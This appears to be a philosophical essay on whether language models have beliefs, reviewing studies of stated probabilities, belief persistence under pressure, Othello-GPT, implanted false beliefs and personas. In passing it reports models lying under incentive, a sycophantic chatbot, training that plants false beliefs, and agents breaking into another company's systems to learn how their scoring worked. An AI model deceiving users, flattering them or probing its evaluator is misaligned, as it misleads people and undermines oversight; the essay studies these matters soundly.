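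Suppose the tipping point is 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) and β is 2. If z is one in three for a patient, the odds are 1 to 2, twice the odds at the tipping point. The formula squares this ratio, so the odds of a yes are 4 to 1, and the model recommends screening 80 per cent of the time. If β were 10, the odds of a yes would be about 1,000 to 1, and the model would in effect be following a strict rule.

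A single number with enough decimal places could encode any pattern of answers, so Smolin and Wilder restrict how z can relate to the answers. β has to be positive, so a higher degree of belief can only make a yes more likely. Given z, the statistical model treats the 16 answers as independent, so z has to account for everything they have in common. When the language model states a probability, its answer should equal z on average, which gives z a scale.

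The researchers estimated α and β from most of the cases and kept the others for testing. For each new patient, they inferred z from a model's three statements about how likely the disease was, then used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the statements.

### Strong models and weak ones

The predictions worked well for the most capable models in all three domains. For example, if such a model screens one patient and not another, the inferred beliefs should usually rank the first patient higher. Concordance, which measures how often the ranking is right, ranged from 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictions accounted for between 60 and 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. They were more likely to say yes as z rose, but the relationship was loose,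 whereas the strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a threshold. Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each opinion with two numbers instead of one, but this barely changed the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder also ran harder tests, in which the observer had to predict answers to kinds of questions it had not seen the model answer. They fitted the formula to two of the three ways of describing the stakes and predicted answers to the third, did the same with the three domains, or did both at once. For instance, an observer who had only seen how a model bets on werewolves and experiments would have to predict which patients it would screen at a stated threshold. For the strongest models, concordance stayed close to 1, and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. They were somewhat less accurate for Werewolf when the observer had only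 the model's statements of likelihood. For weaker models, accuracy dropped considerably.

Weak models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder point out that this need not be irrational, since a cautious person might also avoid bets. In the strongest models these differences largely disappeared, and the estimated tipping points were close to the thresholds in the instructions. For these models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

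The paper suggests in one place that weak models can also usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not ones they hold as probabilities. Its discussion takes a slightly different view, that early language models are not necessarily worth viewing as believers. Both views could be reasonable, because the scores form a gradient and don't show where belief begins.

Another experiment tested whether beliefs belong to a model as a whole or to each conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each of 30 cases in every domain five separate times, without stating a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers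 given after another, but answers given after the same piece were usually better predictors. This gives some support to Goldstein and Lederman's policy of treating each conversation as a separate agent, although the agents evidently share many opinions.

### What a sceptic can accept

These results are close to what an interpretationist would hope for. The shelf robot's behaviour fitted any degree of belief if the interpreter adjusted the robot's desires to match. In these tests, the prompts include instructions on what the model should care about, and the strongest models' tipping points suggest that they follow those instructions. The interpreter therefore has much less freedom to make an odd belief fit the behaviour by attributing an odd desire.

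Many of the beliefs would also be undesigned. For example, nobody at OpenAI intended GPT-5.6 Terra to have an opinion about whether a player called Jamie is a werewolf, and there is no sign that anyone built a part to hold that opinion.

But a hospital's risk calculator could pass much of this test. Suppose it adds up points for age, weight and diabetes, converts the total into a probability, and compares that with whatever threshold a doctor enters. One number would perfectly predict all of its decisions about kidney disease. Wilder accepts in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and says that for it to have them, the predictions must work by treating it as at least somewhat rational. But the calculator can be described this way too. The better reply is that the calculator works on one subject and accepts one kind of instruction, while the strongest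 models transferred to new subjects and new wordings. An interpretationist could then say that the calculator is like the thermostat, and that the language model is a stronger case of the same kind.

The test is good evidence for belief*, since consistent answers to direct and indirect questions are among Schwitzgebel's conditions for it. But Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Fodor would be such a sceptic, because z is a number in the observer's statistics, and nobody has shown that anything inside the language model corresponds to it. A teleosemanticist would ask how the model's states got their functions, which none of the 16 questions addresses. The test also has no bearing on whether belief requires consciousness.

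Posłajko could also accept the results, although he doubts that everything with a given belief has much in common. Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to each language model separately, so their results show that a single model's bets and recommendations are related, but not that two models with the same opinion of Jamie are alike in any other way.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used probes to look for belief-like representations inside language models. The representations did well on accuracy and use and moderately well on coherence, three of the four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. A representationalist should welcome this more than any of the behavioural results. It would be stronger evidence still if altering such a representation changed all 16 answers about a patient together.

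Models may report their degrees of belief better than their priorities. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options that differed in several graded attributes. The choices followed systematic priorities, but the models could only partly report which attribute had mattered most. Asking a model, at least a strong one, can apparently reveal a lot about what it believes, but watching it choose is a safer way to find out what it gives weight to.

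### Talking a model out of what it says

Smolin and Wilder ask a model for one answer and then stop. A believer should also hold on to a belief when someone objects to it without evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models hold on to any beliefs in this way. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, so that giving it up would require changes throughout a person's view of the world.

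Sokol and colleagues chose five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. In each conversation, the user asserts the opposite, the model corrects the user, and the user then applies pressure. Some of the pressure is personal, such as an appeal to friendship, and some is philosophical, such as the argument that a model can't check anything it learned in training. None of it is specific evidence against the claim. They count a model as giving in if it endorses the falsehood or suspends judgement.

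The tests covered eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. In some of the earlier conversations, models including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends must trust each other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek Chat first defended 2 + 2 = 4, then withdrew it when the user applied the models' own admissions about uncertainty to arithmetic. Some of the newer models held out longer and rejected tactics that had worked on their predecessors.

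In supplementary material to an earlier version, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini gave in on all five claims, while the larger GPT-5.2 did not give in once in 65 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also resisted on all five. But when the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and pressed it about the Moon landing, it eventually withdrew its claim. It said it had no justified degree of belief and would say 50 per cent if it had to give a number. The researchers concluded that its earlier resistance had not come from a stable view of the world, since people usually keep their core beliefs when their mood or company changes. This test covered only one model and one topic, which is limited evidence for that conclusion.

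It is also unclear whether the models changed their minds. GPT-5-mini conceded that the Earth is flat "for our purposes", which sounds like agreeing to a game. Gemini 3 Pro said evolution was false, but when the user demanded that it say so once more, it refused and described its earlier answers as an attempt to go along with the user's framework. A change in what a model is trying to do can produce the same words as a change in belief, as Frankish's two readings of the answer about Balzac's wedding showed. Asking the model further questions like Smolin and Wilder's is one way to tell the two apart. If GPT-5.2 were really undecided about the Moon landing, it should be willing to take either side of an even bet on it. If DeepSeek Reasoner believed the Earth was flat, it should plan a flight from Chile to Australia differently.

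The results count most clearly against attributing stable belief* to the weaker models in these conversations, because Schwitzgebel's conditions require a disposition to last unless the model meets new evidence. They count less against belief in general, since someone who is easily talked out of an opinion did have the opinion. Sokol and colleagues say that their argument doesn't require settling whether language models have beliefs, and they allow that the models may have other core beliefs, or inner representations of the right kind. On a representationalist view, a model may still store a belief that it has been persuaded to ignore.

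Models can also change their stated beliefs without being pressured. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that long sessions of talking or reading changed the beliefs that models stated, and that their behaviour changed in line with them. This makes the models unreliable, but it is also what one would expect if the statements expressed beliefs. The statements would be easier to dismiss as empty if the behaviour had not changed too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), long dialogues made models less inclined to endorse mechanistic explanation and more inclined to endorse moral relativism and the idea that nature is conscious. The dialogues began with a framing prompt, but they shifted more of the models' positions than the prompt did by itself. If those answers express opinions, it seems unlikely that anyone designed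 the models to hold them.

Researchers disagree about whether inconsistency goes away as models grow. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions about the same fact. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so that a model can't do well just by knowing the answer. There, size alone did not improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased the number of logical failures. So a model can become more consistent in the views it takes while getting worse at drawing conclusions from them, and anyone who thinks belief depends on overall rationality has to decide which matters more.

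### A board that nobody described

Othello-GPT, which learned only from lists of moves, is the clearest early case of a model learning something that nobody told it. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a disc changes colour when the other player traps it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used this game because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. The model's vocabulary was only 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can move, so it had no symbol for "black" or "white". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied a version trained on games of random legal moves, so the model could not learn to play well. Its only task was to predict a legal next move.

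The researchers' probes and edits showed that the model kept track of the discs. This helps with the task because the legal moves depend on the discs' colours, which keep changing. The researchers were looking for a representation of the board, but they had not put one in the model or built a part to hold it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that good predictions show a model has learned how the underlying world works. They compare Kepler, who could predict where planets would be, with Newton, whose laws also applied to new problems. To test whether a model has knowledge like Newton's, they look at how it generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples.

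For Othello, researchers assigned every possible board a 0 or a 1 at random, then trained the model a little further on some games labelled in this way. Two different series of moves can lead to the same board. If the model represents games by their boards, it should give both series the same label, and it should often give different labels to games that end in different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, while an identical network without prior Othello training scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Four other types of network improved at treating the same board alike after training on Othello, but all of them got worse at telling boards apart.

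Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat different boards as the same when those boards allowed exactly the same legal moves, which is a likely explanation. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still drew a board with the correct legal moves, so it had learned "enough of" the board for the task it was originally trained on.

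Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best matched the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One of them was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

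An interpretationist who had seen only the orbits might have said that the transformer believed Newton's law. The new task shows that they would have been wrong, just as games against beginners can show that a chess program does not particularly favor its queen. Functionalists can draw a similar lesson, because a belief about gravity should lead to conclusions about forces as well as positions.

The two sets of results on Othello are compatible. The probes and edits show that the network used a representation of the board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues show that such networks don't rely on the full board when they learn something new. A representationalist could say that Othello-GPT has beliefs about the board if the representation only has to guide what the system does, but not if it has to be available for any kind of reasoning. A dispositionalist can say that Othello-GPT has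 some of a believer's dispositions within one narrow skill, like Schwitzgebel's driver, who knows when to turn the wheel but couldn't put it into words.

These results fit teleosemantics rather well. Training rewarded the networks only for predicting legal moves, so whatever states it favoured had the function of tracking differences that affect which moves are legal. One would therefore expect a network to confuse boards that allow the same moves, and it does. This confusion isn't clearly an error, because nothing in the network's training required it to tell those boards apart. However, Vafa and colleagues' networks are small and specialised, and a general chatbot with more varied training might benefit more from tracking the whole board.

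### Old bird names

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on outdated bird names, and it then answered questions as if it were the nineteenth century. This looks like a particularly odd undesigned belief, since a list of birds contains no claim about what year it is.

Alternatively, the model may have started to play a part. Someone can write in the style of 1850 without thinking that it is 1850. A wide range of questions would help to decide between these explanations, and *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) lists 81 for detecting a model that behaves like a person of the nineteenth century. Many are just different wordings of "What year is it?" Others are indirect, such as where someone should go if they fall seriously ill, or how to tell whether a storm is coming. One is about when the model was born and how old that makes it, so the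 answer has to fit both the supposed date and simple arithmetic. Another is about which language model it is based on. A model that gave a birth date in 1820 and then named the company that trained it would not have a settled belief about the century.

Even a perfect set of answers would not distinguish the two readings, because a good actor would give the same answers. The model's response to evidence might distinguish them. If shown a newspaper from this year, a model with a false belief about the date should be surprised and correct itself, whereas one playing a part could carry on. If the model corrected itself, an interpretationist or a dispositionalist would have good reason to say that it had believed it was the nineteenth century, regardless of what the researchers intended when they chose the birds.

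A teleosemanticist might still disagree. A model trained on a lot of text has presumably learned to recognise old-fashioned writing, because this helps it predict the next word. Training on old bird names could strengthen the state that does this. But that state would have the function of indicating how old a text is, and nothing in this history gives it the function of indicating today's date. On this view, the model at most represents the conversation as old. Fictionalists don't need to choose between the readings, since the model is an equally good prop for a game about the nineteenth century on either.

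### Beliefs put in on purpose

Engineers can also try to give a model a particular false belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 false claims in *Believe It or Not* and measured how deeply the model believed them. They tested whether it used each claim in related tasks, whether it held to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represented the claim the way they represent things it knows.

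They compared three methods on the model Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was to assert the falsehood in the instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The second, mechanistic editing, was to alter particular connections inside the network so that, for example, the model gives 450°F instead of 350°F as the usual temperature for baking a cake. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that take the falsehood for granted, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

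Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used its new belief about cakes by asking it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these requests mentioned the baking temperature. Models that had read the instructions or the documents usually answered as if cakes baked at 450°F. Mechanistic editing often changed only one aspect of the claim.

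Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would keep a false claim under pressure. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The model that had only read the claim in its instructions often gave it up, while the one trained on documents asserting it mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. In a separate test with a model built for long reasoning, extra time to think made no consistent difference. That model noted that 350°F is common advice but still decided on 450°F.

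This illustrates the difference between accepting something and believing it, which Friedman and Duede thought current probes could not detect. A model that follows its instructions until someone questions them seems to have accepted the claim as a basis for action. As Friedman and Duede would have predicted, an ordinary truth probe missed the difference and marked most of the claims as true, whether they came from instructions or documents. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These caught most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones from the documents, such as the claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The researchers add that even when a probe catches a falsehood, the model does not necessarily disbelieve it, because the probe may be detecting a side effect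 of the training.

Documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the mistake when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with the text. A dispositionalist would call this an in-between belief. A representationalist might say that the new law and the old one are in separate fragments, and that the wording of the request determines which one the model uses.

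Somebody intended the contents of the implanted beliefs, so the beliefs are designed. But that intention does little to explain them, because Slocum and colleagues intended all 24 falsehoods equally under all three methods, and only some took hold. Mechanistic editing, the method closest to building a part to carry the belief, did worst. Training on documents does not specify where or how the network stores the claim, and it produced the states most like ordinary knowledge. Schwitzgebel's example of a robot with an unread file makes the same point about design in principle.

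These results support superficialists and representationalists roughly equally, since the claims that shaped behaviour most robustly were often also the hardest to distinguish inside the model. The results are harder for teleosemantics to explain. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state has to carry information about the world and survive because it does, but no state can carry the information that cakes bake at 450°F, because that is false. A teleosemanticist can answer that the model already had states for cakes and temperatures, whose functions came from ordinary text, and that the documents only combined them in a new way. This seems right, and it would also explain how people can believe falsehoods they read in books.

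Slocum and colleagues' tests don't require that anyone planned the belief, so researchers could use them on the model that learned the old bird names. They could tell it that its training had misled it about the date and ask it to answer from common sense. They could also ask it to estimate how long a letter from London to New York would take, and see whether the answer involved a ship.

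## What follows for attributing mental states to artificial agents

Engineers can use tests like these to predict how a model will answer, but people also attribute beliefs and motives to machines when deciding whether to trust them or whom to blame. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems seemed motivated mainly by a desire to understand how their evaluation's scoring program worked. How strong a claim this is depends on what beliefs and motives are.

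### "We did not program that"

The chatbot discussed earlier had raters who preferred answers that agreed with them. A researcher reports that the chatbot thinks users want to hear that they are right. The company that made it replies that nobody programmed it to think that.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives us a defeasible basis for attributing beliefs and desires to language models, meaning that we may do so until someone gives us a good reason to stop. The company's reply doesn't give interpretationists or dispositionalists such a reason, because they attribute beliefs based on what the chatbot does and would do. The company could make a better objection from what it knows about the chatbot. For example, if the chatbot agrees only with messages containing the words "I think", a rule about those words will predict its answers better than attributing to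 it an opinion about users.

For a representationalist, the reply's value depends on how the company made the system. If programmers wrote every line by hand, they can reliably say what it stores. The makers of a trained network have to look inside it like anyone else, and reading the training data may not help. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports an experiment based on Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy and holds that core beliefs about oneself, such as being worthless or incapable, organise a person's reactions. The researchers trained ten language models only on the immediate reactions that would stem from one such belief. The effect of this training spread to unrelated tasks in the areas that the theory links to the belief, and it remained when the models were given another role. So a company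 could truthfully say that none of its training examples stated a belief, and still have produced a model that behaved as if it had one.

The reply matters most to those who, like Wheeler, trace a model's meaning to its designers' intentions. A teleosemanticist who counts training as selection will ask what the raters rewarded. On Dretske's view, the lack of programming even helps the researcher, because a machine's own meanings have to come from what it learns.

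Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, propose a condition that also favours the researcher. A marionette's behaviour could be as complicated as a person's, yet even an interpretationist would probably not say that it had beliefs. They think this is because explaining each movement involves the puppeteer's thoughts about that very movement. If mental states require behaviour that isn't explained in this way, the nursing robot that Ewa steers has none. Block's lookup machine probably has none either, since programmers chose each of its replies. A company that wanted to refute the researcher would then do better to say that it had programmed the robot's exact words.

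It is unclear how specific the puppeteer's thoughts have to be. In one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's examples, researchers gave a simulated character the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited everyone in town. The researchers' thoughts about a party help explain the invitations, though presumably none of them thought about each invitation. The condition also makes belief depend on where behaviour comes from, which a strict superficialist can't accept.

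### Whether a machine can lie

On the usual definition, people lie when they say something they believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive, because a witness can lie to a court that already knows the truth, but they still require the speaker to believe the statement is false. Smolin and Wilder likewise call deception inherently relative to beliefs. A false statement is therefore not enough for lying or deception. A model that learned from invented documents that cakes bake at 450°F may be sincerely wrong when it says so.

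To test whether a model is lying, researchers have to find out what it believes separately from what it says under pressure. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, does this with several prompts about the same fact. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to defend a client's reputation. The others are neutral and give no such reason. If the model's answers to the neutral prompts are consistent, the researchers treat them as its belief, and they count the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. They check separately whether the belief is true, so they can tell dishonesty from ignorance. They found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

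The method assumes that neutral answers are a good guide to belief. Smolin and Wilder's results support this for strong models, whose stated probabilities predicted their decisions well, but less so for weak ones.

A non-realist can accept nearly all of this. If the model meets the ordinary criteria for believing that the client committed fraud, and denies it to a journalist, Posłajko could say that the model lied and mean it literally. On any theory, users should be careful about relying on a model that has an incentive to mislead. But neither a non-realist nor a realist can use the score to show that the truth was present somewhere inside the model while it wrote the falsehood, because the benchmark compares answers to different prompts and doesn't examine the model's internals. A realist would need further evidence, such as a probe showing that the model marked the sentence as false while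 asserting it.

The model could have been lying even if it was only playing a part. On Frankish's conversational reading, it believes that "fraud" is a suitable answer to one prompt and "no fraud" is suitable for the other, and these beliefs don't conflict. But a press officer who says what she believes to be false is lying even if it is her job, while an actor isn't, because the audience knows it is watching a play. Whether the model lied therefore depends partly on whether its reader can tell that it is speaking for a client, and the model's beliefs do not settle that.

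Something can also deceive without having beliefs. Some orchids look like female wasps, and males that try to mate with them carry their pollen. Training could produce similar deception in a chatbot if raters can't check its work and reward it whenever they think it has succeeded. A teleosemanticist could say that some of the chatbot's states have the function of misleading raters, even if it has no beliefs about whether its work is good. That is a good reason not to trust the chatbot, but a weaker reason to say that it lies.

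### Which thing has the belief

Calling the model a liar also assumes that the same thing gave the neutral answers and made the false statement. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what this thing is. He speaks of quasi-beliefs to avoid first having to decide whether language models believe anything. A system has a quasi-belief that P if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Fodor could therefore agree that a model has a quasi-belief and deny that it has a belief. Attributing a quasi-belief assumes less than attributing Schwitzgebel's belief*, which sets aside only the question of consciousness.

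Congdon objects that one could say ELIZA, the therapist program, quasi-desired to know more about the people it talked to. He feels that ELIZA differs from a language model in more than degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have only quasi-beliefs. An interpretationist could answer that ELIZA's supposed desire, like the thermostat's, predicts little, in ELIZA's case only more questions. But Congdon is right that adding "quasi-" only postpones deciding which systems have beliefs, and people who want to know whether they can harm a machine may not be able to wait for that decision.

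In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates for what has the beliefs. Chalmers rejects the trained model, partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the hardware, because a company may process successive messages in New York, Texas and California, and a single server may handle many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world.

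The next candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. If the company switches to another model halfway through, a new instance takes over. Chalmers prefers to say that the user is still talking to the same thing, a "thread" made up of the conversation's successive instances.

Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models replaces one mind with another, because a model carries forward much more than the text. At each step, it uses stored results from processing every earlier token (a word or part of a word). In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to the previous hundred, each carrying 128 numbers. Some links of this kind seem to carry plans. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found that it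 had represented "rabbit" before starting that second line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would get the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

Even a single instance can change character. Chalmers gets emails from people who think a conscious being has emerged in their conversations with a chatbot, and he proposes to call this supposed being Aura. Training can also change a model's character. After researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, it said it would invite Hitler to dinner. Beckmann and Butlin call a stable character of this kind a persona. They suggest that a mind might be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the mechanisms in the model that produce that persona wherever it appears.

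To test how a persona lasts through a conversation, Beckmann and Butlin used one in which the model Qwen 3 32B had taken on the persona Aura, and altered only the states stored from the model's own earlier replies. When asked ten times who it was, the altered version answered every time that it was a language model, while the unaltered version answered every time that it was a ghost in the machine. The experiment, which they call preliminary, suggests that the persona persists partly through the model's stored states, as well as through the text of the conversation.

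Still, a new persona can draw on everything its predecessor stored. If it were a separate mind, it would start out remembering someone else's thoughts, which favours treating the switch as a change of personality in one mind. The railway worker Phineas Gage's personality changed greatly after an iron rod passed through his head, but we don't usually say that a new person took his place.

The theories give different reasons for choosing which candidate has the beliefs. An interpretationist should choose whichever has the most coherent and predictable beliefs, which may well be a persona. A representationalist also wants to know which representations persist and what they do. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Lampinen and colleagues found that the internal mark that separates true from false claims can depend on the persona. If so, a model that contradicts itself under pressure may have switched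 personas and be saying what the new persona takes to be true. A teleosemanticist has some reason to favour the model, because the model is what was trained, although a conversation could perhaps inherit functions from the model as an animal inherits them from its ancestors. Fictionalists must also choose, because they need to know which remarks belong to the same character.

Whether a belief belongs to one copy of a robot or to all of them can also depend on the belief. If a nurse tells one copy of the nursing robot that the pills have moved from the drawer, a copy on another ward will still look in the drawer. Both copies may believe that paracetamol lowers a fever, because they learned it in the same training. To correct a belief about the pills, an engineer has to find the copy that holds it, but correcting the belief about fever would probably mean retraining the model.

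### Whether beliefs and desires bring welfare

If a machine has desires, events can satisfy or frustrate them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this may be enough for things to go well or badly for it. They focus on language agents, programs that add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. The party planner was one. Its program recorded its observations as English sentences and used the language model to pick out the important ones and plan each day. It invited people to the party, asked them what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans.

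Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories allow such an agent to have beliefs and desires. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist can point to how it arranges the party. It also meets Fodor's requirement, because sentences in its memory guide what it does, which makes English its language of thought. Psychofunctionalists might disagree, as might philosophers who think belief involves conscious experience.

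They then combine this conclusion with the main theories of wellbeing. If a life goes well when one gets what one wants, a successful party is good for an agent that wanted it to succeed. If a life goes well through goods such as knowledge and achievement, the agent may have those too. The hardest case is hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter. If pleasure is a special feeling, a language agent probably has none. But many philosophers explain pleasure by desire, so that an experience is pleasant if one wants to be having it. Perhaps an agent could want to have some of its own representations in this way.

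The obvious objection is that none of this matters if the agent has no conscious experience, because only a conscious being can have wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this view the Consciousness Requirement. A thermostat can succeed in keeping an empty room at the right temperature without making anyone better off.

One of their answers uses a "zombie", an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. According to the Consciousness Requirement, the zombie's successes do it no good. They think it would be odd if giving the zombie a single permanent experience, a blank white visual field, suddenly made its friendships and achievements good for it. They add that someone whose desire is satisfied while they sleep might say on waking that their life had improved in the night.

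The white field case shows that not just any experience is enough. But a defender of the requirement can agree and say that the experience has to be connected to the good in question, as when someone is glad that a friend has come. The sleeper is a weak counterexample because they are conscious at other times and care about what happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if the capacity for consciousness is enough, a being could have wellbeing without ever having an experience. That is a fair objection to requiring only the capacity, but people who think welfare is about how life feels can require actual experience at some time. The dispute depends on whether satisfying a desire is good for a thing that never feels anything, and a theory of belief can't settle that.

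Rival interpretations of the warehouse robot may differ on how much it values finding a part on shelf A. If no fact determines which interpretation is correct, there is also no fact about how much the robot benefits from finding a part there. This is a greater problem for interpretationists than for representationalists, who can hope to find the robot's preferences stored somewhere.

Non-realists face a different difficulty. If calling a robot a believer is partly a decision about how to use a word, it would be strange for that decision to give the robot a claim on our help. Posłajko could say that we should settle the moral question first and let the answer guide our use of the word. A fictionalist can say that the party planner wants its party only within the fiction, so we owe it nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat companies similarly. They accept that saying Microsoft has beliefs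 and desires is a useful fiction, but deny that it really has any in the sense that matters to wellbeing.

If desires do matter, it makes no difference whether someone designed them. The robot in the depot learned on its own to keep leaking parcels away from the rest. If it really wants them kept apart, its owners could not find out what is good for it by reading its specification. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved that any machine has wellbeing, but they think the chance is high enough to call for extreme caution. They hold that it would be wrong to lower a machine's wellbeing without a benefit that makes up for it.

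Who has the belief also matters. If each conversation is a separate subject, a company that serves a million conversations may have a million sets of interests to consider, but it may have only a few if the subject is a persona that recurs across conversations.

### Whether an undesigned belief excuses the maker

Suppose the chatbot that agrees with its users tells a patient he is right to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, and he has a stroke. The company says the chatbot came to believe this by itself. Beckmann and Butlin note that we hold individuals responsible for their own actions but not for those of others, and that we may wish to extend this practice to AI.

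The argument for excusing the company is that it lacked control and foresight. We don't usually blame people for harm they neither intended nor could have foreseen. Nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to have this belief, and nobody could have predicted everything it would come to think. The argument is stronger on a view like Dretske's, on which the belief is the chatbot's own. Parents similarly stop being answerable for their children's opinions at some point. But if the company is not responsible and the chatbot can't be, perhaps because it cannot understand blame, then nobody is responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

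On the other side, we often hold people responsible for what others believe. If a dog takes a postman for a burglar and bites him, the owner may have to pay, even though nobody designed the dog's belief. Employers can be liable for an employee's honest mistake at work, although employees undoubtedly have minds of their own. In these cases we ask who kept the dog or profited from the work, and whether they took reasonable care. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings can expect it to pick up something that nobody intended, even if it can't always say what. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, for example, used a theory of human psychology to predict where a change would spread. A company that could have tested for such a problem and did not can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

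The case against excusing the company seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on denying that the chatbot has beliefs. Even if the chatbot's belief is as real as any human's, the company still chose how to train the chatbot and decided to offer it to patients. If the company didn't design the belief, it may not have meant any harm, which could reduce its blame, but it may still have taken too little care.

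A company also can't easily combine this excuse with the defence that it never programmed the belief. If that defence shows that the chatbot had no such belief, there is no belief to share the blame. On Zawidzki's social account, being a believer means being open to complaint and correction. So even if the belief is real, a company that uses this excuse would have to let people hold the chatbot to what it says, and could not dismiss its words as mere output when a patient quoted them back.

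### What people mean when they say it

Replacing the word "belief" doesn't help while people disagree about what the replacement means. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a satirical dialogue, a speaker mentions a model's beliefs and, when asked whether this just means a probability distribution, agrees to call it that. Someone else then objects that the numbers may not act like real probabilities. The speaker tries "belief-like representation", and the audience asks what that means. When the speaker tries "risk representations", the objection is that models don't feel things.

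Datteri's classification shows how many claims one sentence can cover. Suppose several people say that the nursing robot believes the pills are in the drawer:

- A realist thinks that the robot literally has this belief.
- A reductionist, perhaps an engineer, thinks that it has no beliefs but is in some physical or computational state, such as a memory entry reading "drawer", that makes the remark reasonable.
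- A fictionalist, such as someone playing with a child on the ward, means that the robot believes it in the story they have made up.
- An eliminativist thinks that the robot has no such belief, and may say that it does to influence someone who is listening.
- An agnostic has no view about the robot's mind.

The agnostic may also be an instrumentalist, who assumes the robot has beliefs to predict its behavior, as a mathematician may assume something for the sake of a proof.

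Datteri defines attributing a belief to a robot as believing that the robot has it. By this definition, only realists attribute beliefs to robots, and others merely talk as if they were doing so. This conflicts with the common claim that people can attribute mental states to robots without taking a position on whether those states are real. The disagreement is partly about what "attribute" means, and a dispositionalist might find Datteri's distinction too sharp. A nurse who denies that robots have beliefs, but relies on this robot's beliefs as she would on a colleague's, could be somewhere between believing and not believing that it has them.

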